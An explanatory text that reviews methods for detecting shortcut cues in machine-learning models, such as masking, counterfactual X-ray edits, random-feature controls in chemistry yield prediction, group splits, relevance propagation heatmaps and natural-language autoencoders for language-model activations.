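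| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks did little better than guessing, as expected of networks that had learned the target. However, doctors diagnose glaucoma from the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks in the glaucoma images only. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0 for networks trained on the disc alone. Networks trained with the disc hidden also separated the groups better as the black mask grew, up to a point.

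The networks seem to have treated a large disc as a sign of glaucoma. Enlarging a cut-out also exposes a thin ring of the surrounding eye, and a network might respond to that ring. But the hidden-disc result supports the same conclusion with neither the disc nor a ring visible. Disc size varies between populations, so this cue could make the networks less accurate for people whose discs are usually larger or smaller than those in the training data. The masking scores didn't reveal the cue because it was in the same place as the target.

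### Adding or removing one feature

Masking also does not show which features outside the mask a network used. To test one feature, researchers can add or remove it while keeping the rest of the input the same, as Pfungst did when he nodded on purpose.

Changing a feature is a better test of whether a network responds to it than comparing images that already differ in it. Suppose that, for the two hospitals whose X-rays differ by a printed letter, a network's average pneumonia score is 0.80 for images with the letter and 0.30 for images without it. The letter may not be causing the difference, because patients at the hospital that prints it are more often ill, and a network that scored pneumonia perfectly from the lungs alone would also give them higher scores. Erasing the letter and running the same images through the network again keeps the patients the same, so their health can't explain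 any change in the score. If the average falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the letter was responsible for 0.05 of the score, and if it falls to 0.30, the letter explains the whole difference.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(letter = absent), to distinguish it from selecting images that already lack a letter. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, argues that scientists should build datasets that allow interventions from the start. Each example would come with a physical simulation, so that anyone could, for instance, change the load on a bracket and calculate the correct new answer. Wilke writes that an intervention on a suspected shortcut "settles it". This is true inside the simulation, but Wilke also notes that a conclusion about a real object is only as good as the simulation's match to that object.

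Researchers cannot give a patient a different disease and repeat the X-ray, so *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to edit a real X-ray according to a written instruction, such as to add a lung mass. A radiologist and a radiology resident first reviewed 800 edited images without knowing the instructions and judged about 93% realistic. The requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of cases for six conditions. Results for emphysema and small lung nodules were poorer, and the team dropped both from the later tests.

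They then added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none, and compared the scores of four existing diagnostic models before and after. If a model recognises each condition by its own signs, adding a hernia should raise its score for hernia and leave its score for pneumonia unchanged. In all four models, adding one condition also changed the scores for others. Even in Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised an image's percentile for the other conditions by 20 to 58 points. In ElixrB, adding a different condition raised an image's percentile for pneumonia or pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) by 58 to 75 points.

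Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another, perhaps because sick patients tend to have several findings at once. But the edits were imprecise. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the images edited to show most other conditions, and in 92% of those edited to show edema. A model that gives such an image a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct. Edema often accompanies heart trouble in real patients, so the generator was reproducing a correlation from its own training data. This is a problem for a tool meant to find models that do the same.

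Unrequested findings probably don't explain all the increases, because scores also rose for conditions that the readers seldom saw in the edited images. But edema scores from two models rose whatever the edit had added, which could also be a response to some faint trace that the generator leaves in every image. Running an X-ray through the generator with an instruction to add nothing would help separate the two explanations.

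An edit that leaves the prediction unchanged can also mislead. If a letter, a border and a difference in contrast all identify the same hospital, erasing the letter may hardly affect the predictions of a network that can still use the other two. Researchers would have to remove all three before they could rule out that the network relies on which hospital an image came from.

### Scrambling the answers

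Pfungst's most famous control was to make sure nobody present knew the answer. One equivalent for a neural network is to shuffle the labels, train a new network on the shuffled data, and test it on held-out cases whose labels are also shuffled. The network should do no better than chance. If it does better, the procedure is leaking the test labels into training. This can happen when someone selects, from 5,000 random measurements, those that best match the labels before splitting the samples into training and test sets.

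Passing this test does little to rule out a cue, though, because shuffling breaks the label's link to the cue as well as to the target. In the two-hospital example, a network that uses the letter scores 90% on the real labels. After a full shuffle, it scores about 50%, as does a network that uses the lungs.

Shuffling the labels only within each hospital is more informative. Hospital A keeps its 450 pneumonia labels and 50 healthy ones, but they now belong to random patients there, and hospital B's labels are shuffled the same way. The labels no longer depend on the patients' lungs, but the letter still matches 900 of the 1,000. A network trained on these labels could score about 90% by recognising the hospital, and that score would measure how well the hospital alone predicts the labels. The EEG researchers did something similar when they gave each stretch of a recording its own made-up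 category. Like the proxy models in materials science, this tests the dataset and not any particular network.

### Replacing chemistry with random numbers

Researchers can replace the inputs with noise instead of scrambling the answers. A public dispute in chemistry over this control shows how useful it is and how easily people can overinterpret it.

Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, used a robot-assisted method to run thousands of versions of one reaction, which joins a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom with the help of palladium. Each version combined different ingredients, including one of 22 additives that might spoil the reaction. The chemists described the ingredients by 120 calculated properties, such as the way their atoms vibrate, and trained models to predict the yield, the percentage of the possible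 product that a reaction delivers. The best model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, not a neural network. On a random split, its typical error in predicted yield was 7.8 percentage points, according to *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*.

Chuang and Keiser replaced each molecule's chemical properties with its own fixed set of random numbers and trained the same kind of model on them. It predicted yields almost as well. "Any model that succeeds isn't using chemistry," Keiser told Chemistry World about this version. In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (Chuang and Keiser, 2018), they wrote that the study's design could not distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained on noise.

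The random numbers worked because they identified each additive. Each additive appeared in about 180 reactions, so a random split that used 70% of the data for training put roughly 126 of those reactions in the training set. A model could learn that the additive with a certain string of numbers usually ruins the reaction, and then apply this to the remaining 54 without any other information about the additive.

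The original team replied in *Response to Comment* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018). They argued that the two models could be told apart because the one with chemical properties did significantly better on molecules absent from the training data. A label that only identifies a molecule doesn't help a model make predictions about a new one. Jesús Estrada added in Chemistry World that the test molecules should include some with extreme results, since a model with no information about a new additive can still do well by predicting an average yield if the additive's true yield is close to average.

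Keiser's conclusion was narrower than the headlines suggested. In UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), he said the control did not show that chemical features were irrelevant, only that "this machine learning study has failed to prove" they mattered. When noise does as well as the real inputs in a random-feature control, the score is no evidence that the model used what the inputs mean, though the model may still have done so.

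*Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets* (Zahrt, Henle and Denmark, 2020) shows how much a test's result depends on how the data are split. The researchers used 1,075 reactions that combined 43 catalysts with 25 pairs of starting materials, training models on 384 and testing them on the other 691. With a random split, none of three sets of chemical descriptors did significantly better than random numbers used in their place. When every test reaction contained at least one ingredient absent from training, all three did. When every ingredient was new, the random-number model failed completely, while the chemical models retained some accuracy. From the random split alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the descriptors were worthless.

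The Princeton chemists later repeated their study with a harder split in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). They left out all the reactions of one additive, trained on the rest, and did this for each additive in turn. They compared the results with two baselines, one that used random numbers in place of chemical properties and one that averaged the yields of training reactions with the same other ingredients. The random forest with chemical properties beat both, but its advantage over random numbers was only 2 to 6%, which they admitted was too small to make the model more useful for prediction. On a second dataset, with 740 reactions of 37 alcohols, no method did significantly better than any other, including the plain average.

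So Estrada's team was right that the chemical properties contributed something, although the original score was poor evidence of it, as Chuang and Keiser had argued. Żurański and colleagues replaced the properties of one ingredient at a time with noise and found that only those of the additive mattered. The most important was a measurement that reflects the surroundings of one carbon atom. Additives that poisoned the reaction tended to have a hydrogen atom on that carbon, which suggested how palladium might break them down, and laboratory experiments supported this explanation.

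### Splitting the data by source

The harder splits in these chemistry studies put each group of related examples entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The cues that such a split can expose depend on how the examples are grouped.

| Group kept together | A cue it can expose | A cue it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or laboratory | Marks and scanner traces peculiar to one site | Chest drains, which patients have at every site |
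| Author | One chemist's style | Habits that a whole field shares |
| Scaffold, the ring framework of a molecule | Similarity to a known framework | An author's style, if it carries over to other frameworks |
| Date, with earlier data for training | Cues that disappear when equipment or habits change | Cues that stay the same for years |

The author-recognition model often recognized chemists from molecules whose scaffolds were not in its training data, so a scaffold split would not have removed the chemist's style as a cue.

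A lower score after a split of this kind doesn't prove that a network used a cue either, because new molecules may be harder to predict for chemical reasons, and a new hospital may see milder cases. Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on 22,004 American images. The networks trained on images without the lungs scored poorly, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, as one would expect if they had relied on peculiarities of the Spanish collection. But networks trained only on the lungs did no better, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.60 when the images were cut to the exact lung outline, and a marker in the corner of the image can't explain their low scores.

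The test also needs a good number of groups to give a dependable answer. In the reaction study, the typical error ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points across additives and from 9 to 41 across alcohols. A team that held out just one molecule, or one hospital, could have gotten a misleading impression of its model. Żurański and colleagues add that researchers must choose the model's features and settings again each time they leave a group out, or information about that group will leak into the training.

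### Removing the information in one variable

Particle physicists can test how much a network depends on a quantity without masking or editing anything. They weight the training examples so that the quantity no longer helps to distinguish the classes, then train a new network on the weighted data. They call this planing because it flattens the quantity's distribution. If the new network performs much worse than the original, the quantity was important.

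In the two-hospital example, 450 of the pneumonia images come from hospital A and 50 from hospital B. Each pneumonia image from B therefore gets a weight of 9 and each one from A a weight of 1, so that both hospitals contribute 450. The healthy images get the opposite weights, 9 for A and 1 for B. The letter now agrees with the diagnosis for 900 of a total weight of 1,800, which is no better than chance, so learning it doesn't help a network predict the diagnosis.

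Physicists use planing on jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. A jet's mass helps to identify what produced it, but physicists may want to know what else a network has learned. Even if mass isn't an input, the network might infer it from the other inputs. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) shows that planing still works in that case. After planing for mass, one input that described the jet's shape no longer separated the classes, because it had helped only through its correlation with mass. Other inputs remained informative. Earlier, in an idealised search for a heavy particle at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists had used the loss of sensitivity after planing to gauge how much a variable contributed.

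If severe pneumonia is more common at one hospital, weighting the data to remove the hospital's influence also removes part of the difference between severe and mild disease, and a drop in the score could come from either. The weighted results can also be unreliable. In the example, 100 cue-conflicting images carry half of the total weight, so a few odd ones among them can change the result. No balancing weights exist for the early COVID-19 datasets with a separate source for each diagnosis, because those datasets contain no conflicting images. The method also requires retraining, so it measures how much a network can learn without the variable, and only indirectly how the original network used it.

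### Statistical tests for a known confounder

When retraining is impractical, a team can test the existing model's outputs. The partial confounder test checks whether the prediction ŷ is independent of the confounder c, given the true answer y. For example, among patients with the same diagnosis, the output of a model that has learned the disease should not depend on the hospital.

Suppose the model gives the 450 pneumonia patients at hospital A an average score of 0.90 and the 50 at hospital B an average of 0.40. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the team shuffles the hospital names among the pneumonia patients, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. If almost no shuffle produces a gap of at least 0.50, the model's output depends on something connected with the hospital. That may still be a legitimate difference between the patients, because hospital A treats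 the serious cases and severe pneumonia is easier to see.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than twenty detection methods in one piece of software. The software analyzes embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each image before giving its answer, so it uses slightly more of the network's internals than the other tests here. Much as those tests do with the output, it checks whether the embedding contains information about a patient's sex, age or race beyond what the diagnosis explains.

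The researchers first tried twelve of the methods on artificial embeddings in which they had planted a cue of known strength. When there was no cue, three methods still flagged one every time. When the cue shifted the affected numbers by a fifth of a standard deviation, five methods flagged it, and at four fifths or more, eight did. The other four never flagged anything. Requiring at least seven of the twelve to agree eliminated the false alarms but also missed the weakest cue.

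On real chest X-rays, between six and eight of thirteen methods detected the patient's sex in embeddings from seven networks trained in different ways. Three of the thirteen always raise an alarm, and without them the count was three to five out of ten. For age and race it was three or four, and on a second dataset it was lower still. Five methods raised most of the alarms on X-rays, including the three that always do. A fourth always raised false alarms on artificial data once the embeddings had 512 numbers, and the embeddings from at least one X-ray network had 768.

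Cajas and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods reveals how a network stores information. This is plausible for sex, which a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from one network's embeddings. But the same kind of classifier found no sign of race, and much of the remaining evidence about race comes from methods with a record of false alarms. The software also gave identical patterns of alarms for age and race in every network, which the team attributed to thresholds too coarse to show the difference.

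Even a reliable alarm would show only that the network has encoded the information. A woman's chest X-ray looks different from a man's, so a network that describes the image well will record the difference whether or not it affects the diagnosis. The researchers accept this and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Shortcut testing checks for such an effect by training several versions of a network that encode, say, age more or less strongly. If the differences in performance between age groups grow and shrink with the encoding, the network's use of age is probably contributing to them.

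### What someone has to suspect first

All of the statistical tests, and planing, require a record of the suspected variable for each patient. Editing requires someone to think of the feature and be able to draw it convincingly. None of these methods would have found the reversed black and white in the emergency X-rays at Mount Sinai before a person noticed it.

Some of the other controls require less prior knowledge. To cover the lungs, a team only has to know where the disease should be, and to split the data by hospital, it only has to know where each image came from. Testing with random features requires no theory about the cue. But these tests don't identify the cue precisely. The networks trained on X-rays without lungs were clearly using something, but the scores could not show whether it was a tube, a border or the noise of a particular scanner. The glaucoma networks passed the masking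 test, and Sourget's team discovered their dependence on disc size, a mistake doctors sometimes make too, only by testing for it.

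## Can explanation methods show which cue a model uses?

If a network still diagnoses pneumonia when the lungs are hidden, it must be using a cue elsewhere in the X-ray. Attribution methods can narrow down where that cue is by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For an image, these scores can be drawn as colours over the pixels to form a heatmap. In heatmaps of COVID-19 X-rays, DeGrave's team saw high scores on markers and image borders.

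A heatmap is the result of a calculation that can be done in several ways, not a direct record of what the network responded to.

### Sharing the output among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output, such as its score for "horse", among the neurons of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. Each neuron in a layer adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic rule, in which a neuron divides its share of the output, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed.

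Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 1 and 3. The first input contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the second 1 × 3 = 3, so the neuron outputs 5. If this is also the network's output, there are 5 units of relevance to divide between the inputs. The first input gets 2/5 of them, which is 2, and the second gets 3/5, which is 3.

If the same neuron were deep inside a larger network and had received 10 units from the layers above, its inputs would get 4 and 6. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it gets from each of them. In symbols:

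Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i contributes to neuron j, Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and k runs over all of that neuron's inputs.

Every neuron hands on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the scores of all the pixels p sum to the network's output:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

This makes it possible to add up the scores in one region and say, for example, that the corner of a photograph accounts for 3 of the 5 units. But the condition does not determine how to divide the output, since scores of 1 and 4 also sum to 5. The proportional rule is one choice, and it becomes awkward when contributions have opposite signs. If two inputs contribute 6 and −1, the rule gives them relevances of 6 and −1, while a common variant that counts only positive contributions gives them 5 and 0. If they contribute 100 and −99, the proportional rule gives them relevances of 100 and −99, even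 though the output is only 1. Another variant prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, but then the scores no longer sum exactly to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for different models and layers.

An older approach uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For the neuron above, the gradient is 1 for the first input and 3 for the second, whatever their values. If the second input were 0, it would contribute nothing and get no relevance, but its gradient would still be 3.

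Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two methods on a network that played the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The relevance scores followed the ball and, later in training, also the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the bricks. The gradient was strongest around the ball, where a different ball position would have changed the output most, and did not highlight the tunnel.

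### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A heatmap explains one prediction. PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection that Lapuschkin's team studied, contains 9,963 photographs, and few people would look carefully at that many heatmaps. The team therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the photographs of horses.
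2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same shape and size.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each heatmap is a point with links to the heatmaps most like it.
4. Calculate the graph's eigenvalues and look for a large gap between one and the next, which indicates how many separate groups there are.
5. Divide the heatmaps into that many clusters and have a person look at each.

Six heatmaps that form two groups of three can illustrate the fourth step. Each heatmap has a link of strength 1 to the other two in its group and no links to the other group. The links go into a table called the graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one heatmap's links, and the other entries are the link strengths with a minus sign, so the first row is 2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0. The table's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it scales certain vectors, are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zero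 eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected groups.

Real groups are rarely completely unconnected. If a link of strength 0.1 joins one heatmap in the first group to one in the second, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.06, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14. The large gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so the method still suggests two groups.

Only the last step involves judging whether the model is right. The algorithm can show that a classifier treats some horse photographs differently from others, but a person has to recognise that the classifier's cue for one group has nothing to do with horses.

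### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

In the best-known result of this work, the model that followed the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, although it is often described as a neural network. A Fisher-vector classifier summarises small patches of an image in a long list of statistics and then classifies the list. Relevance propagation works for these classifiers as well as for neural networks.

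About a fifth of the horse photographs had a text tag naming their source. For some of these, the classifier's heatmap was brightest over the tag, in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a neural network on the same collection, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Both models had excellent test accuracy.

The researchers then checked the heatmaps by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's output changed from car to horse. Pfungst had worked in the same order, first spotting the head movement and then making it himself.

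Spectral Relevance Analysis found four strategies behind the classifier's answer "horse". One cluster of heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other things found at riding events. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. The tag probably formed two clusters because the method compares where relevance falls, and the tag's position differs between the two formats.

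Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain how the tag got into the data. The organisers had gathered the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed the watermark for years. The same classifier recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails, but these cues accompany boats and trains in the world, not just in the dataset.

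The neural network had its own cue for a different class, aeroplanes, which it recognised by the padding added to their photographs. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had to pad the borders of other photographs. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, which made their padding distinctive. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly.

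The team had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the padding, and looked again only because of the large eigenvalue gaps for aeroplanes. This is good evidence that sorting heatmaps can expose an unsuspected cue, though this cue affected many pictures and always fell in the same part of the image. A network that diagnoses glaucoma from the size of the optic disc would produce heatmaps centred on the disc, where a doctor would expect them, so the clusters would look reassuring. When the clusters isolate a cue, researchers can also use them as group labels for correcting the model.

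### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Samek and Müller write that, in the extreme case, explaining a single test image can reveal that a classifier relies on something like the copyright tag. That is true if the image contains the tag. With tags on one in five horse photographs, someone who opens ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one photograph in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be below 10%. The viewer would also have to realise that the bright patch in the corner mattered.

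In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work for someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. They planted a cue in some networks' training data. One cue was the hospital tag "MGH", which they added to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were vertical stripes and a slight background blur that is hard to see.

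To confirm that a network used its cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class. They counted a network as a cue-follower if it then switched more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the cue. The normal networks used for comparison switched fewer than 10%, whichever cue the researchers added.

They tested four gradient-based methods of making heatmaps. Because they had planted the tag, they knew that an ideal heatmap for a model that relied on the tag would highlight only the tag. They compared the real heatmaps with this ideal using a standard index of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for images that contained the tag.

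| Heatmap method | Bone age, network uses the tag | Bone age, network ignores the tag | Dog breeds, network uses the tag | Dog breeds, network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the network used it, but they often highlighted it when the network ignored it too. For dog breeds the two cases were almost indistinguishable, so a bright tag would have been poor evidence that the network relied on it. A printed tag has sharp edges, which some of these methods may highlight in any image. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites an earlier test, by a team that overlaps with Adebayo's, concerning methods that give the same explanation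 even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, and so can't be explaining anything the network has learned.

All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even for researchers who knew it was there.

Someone who does not know about a cue may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the heatmaps of cue-followers and normal networks on clean images. Similar heatmaps would give a user no reason to suspect a cue. On bone age, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag. The lower figures are weak support for this, because on the team's scale 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. Still, a hospital checking one network has no normal counterpart to compare it with, and the heatmaps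 of two normal networks trained separately might differ as much.

Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. When the researchers tested for the cues, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of cue-followers and normal networks did not differ significantly. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image contains the cue, the method tends to return more training images that also contain it, so the user first has to pick such a test image.

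The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The team warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Cue-follower, no warning | Cue-follower, warning |
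|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV concept scores rejected the cue-follower. Even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the cue-follower one point below the normal network, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong.

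This study didn't include relevance propagation or any method that sorts heatmaps into clusters, so its results don't contradict the discovery of the aeroplane padding. They do count against the common practice of looking at a handful of heatmaps, seeing nothing odd and concluding that the network is sound.

### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the way Adebayo's team had measured success. They created perfect heatmaps for simple pictures of shapes, and a second set of heatmaps made of random noise. On the index for known cues, the perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the index for unknown cues, the perfect heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Because these indices barely separate perfect explanations from noise, they are of little use for judging the real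 explanations that fall in between.

A more direct proposed test uses a second model to predict, from an explanation, whether the network being explained follows a particular cue. For each cue, 100 networks that followed it and 100 that did not were trained. The second model was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Random guessing would be right half the time.

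With heatmaps, the second model was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture. With influential training images, it was right 80 to 89% of the time. Heatmaps of pictures without the cue also let it identify cue-followers 84 to 90% of the time, as long as the pictures belonged to the class that the cue had accompanied in training. The heatmaps therefore contained traces of the cue even when the cue was absent, though Cardozo and colleagues note that people often cannot see such traces.

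This result qualifies Adebayo's conclusion but does not give hospitals a usable tool. The researchers trained the second model on 140 networks. They knew which of these followed a cue, and those that did all followed the same cue the model would later have to detect. Nobody could train a detector this way for a cue they had not thought of. It would be more useful to know whether a detector trained on many kinds of planted cue would recognise a new kind.

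### When an uninformative input earns weight

Even when an attribution method correctly scores a feature highly because the model uses it, the feature may carry no information about the target. Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised this problem for brain imaging in a 2014 paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

Take a model with two inputs. The first measures a signal plus some noise, and the second measures only the same noise:

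x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the noise is unrelated to their health. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because the subtraction cancels the noise and leaves only the signal. This model gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, with the opposite sign, although x₂ alone can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another input.

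For a sick patient with a noise value of 4, x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 4. The output is 1, and relevance propagation assigns 5 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. The scores sum to the output, as they should, but someone who read them as signs of disease would wrongly conclude that a high x₂ is strong evidence against it.

In a chest X-ray, the brightness of the lungs depends on both disease and exposure, while the brightness of an empty corner depends only on exposure. A network could use the corner to correct for exposure, as a careful radiologist might. The heatmap would then highlight the corner, as it would for a network that relied on a hospital's letter printed there.

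Removing the feature does not show which of the two is happening. If the noise in the example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, a model with only x₁ is right about 60% of the time, while the model with both inputs is always right. Hiding the empty corner of an X-ray could lower a network's accuracy for the same reason. Training a new network on the corner alone is more informative, because it would do well if the corner contained the printed letter but no better than chance if the corner showed only the exposure.

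The same difficulty affects the grading of explanation methods. A popular test masks the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which explanations that relied on suppressor variables scored well on such tests. They instead graded explanations by whether these pointed to the right moment in a recording. On a task that involved counting kicks in a series of drum sounds, SHAP ranked first when graded by masking and last when graded by the known positions of the kicks.

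One study compared explanation methods that need no access to a network's weights. The researchers cut a recording into tenths of a second, made 3,000 copies with different pieces silenced, and recorded the model's output for each. They then fitted a simpler model to predict the output from the list of silenced pieces. For a network that detected the word "little", the explanations located the word almost perfectly. The researchers also planted coughs at known positions in recordings of happy speech, which raised a network's AUC for happiness from 0.761 to 0.943, and used this known cue to illustrate how explanations can uncover a spurious one.

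Attribution has a good defence against the suppressor argument. An attribution describes the model, and the model in the example does use x₂. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide this dependence from anyone who wants to know how the model might fail. If a new clinic's equipment recorded the noise in x₂ at twice the strength, for example, the output would become signal − noise, and the accuracy would fall from 100% to about 60%.

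Samek and Müller's distinction between the question an explanation method answers and the purpose for which somebody uses it supports this defence. A suppressor variable's score is justified if the purpose is to find out what a model depends on. But they also recommend explanations for making scientific discoveries, for example about which genes are linked to a disease, and Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest inferring new knowledge from models that seem trustworthy. The suppressor argument is much stronger against this use. A gene could get a high score only because it helps the model correct for differences between laboratories.

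For linear models, Haufe and colleagues recommended looking at how each input varies with the model's output instead of at the weights. In the example, x₁ rises and falls with the output and x₂ does not, so x₂ correctly drops out of the list of disease signs. But this measure would also give a high score to a third input that copied the signal, even if the model ignored it. That input might be useful to a scientist looking for signs of disease, but its score would mislead someone trying to find out which cue the model uses.

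### Translating a network's activity into text

A heatmap shows where in the input the relevant information was, but the viewer has to guess what that information was. Researchers who study large language models have recently tried to get explanations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

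The method starts with an activation, the list of numbers a layer of the model computes while processing a text. One copy of the model turns the activation into a short English description. Another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

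These descriptions can reveal problems nobody was looking for. In one case, they suggested that early versions of Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as a Russian speaker, although nothing in the prompt pointed to Russian. The team then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. A heatmap over the words of the prompt could hardly have suggested this, because the fault was in the training data.

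*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, argues that a good reconstruction doesn't make the description true. The second copy needs only enough information to identify the activation it should rebuild. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words may be enough to identify the activation, so the claim about softening bad news, which is the actual explanation, could be wrong without lowering the score. Similarly, a description of an activation in an X-ray network could correctly link it to images from one hospital but wrongly call it a sign of severe pneumonia.

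Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results fit this criticism. When they deleted single claims about the input text from the descriptions, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim, which suggests that a claim can improve the score by being close to the truth, as well as by being true. Invented details also did not become rarer during training. The team ran the deletion test only on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and not on claims about what the model was doing.

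Besides using the reconstruction score, the researchers tested descriptions by altering the model's activity. In one experiment, the description of an activation indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description and used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Like pasting the tag onto the Ferrari, this tests whether changing the suspected cause changes the output. The critique accepts such experiments as proper evidence, but notes that they are hardest to do where people most want the tool, such as when checking whether a model has a hidden goal. Altering an activation may show that it affects the model's behaviour without showing that "goal" or "belief" is the right word for it.

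Cues in scientific data are easier to check. If a description of an X-ray network mentioned a printed letter, researchers could erase the letter and see whether the diagnosis changed, so the description would only have to suggest the experiment. So far, this work concerns language models, and the case for using it on networks that predict diseases or molecular activity rests on analogy.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used relevance propagation in an improved version of a "lens" that reads out the concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses, but they describe the results as preliminary.

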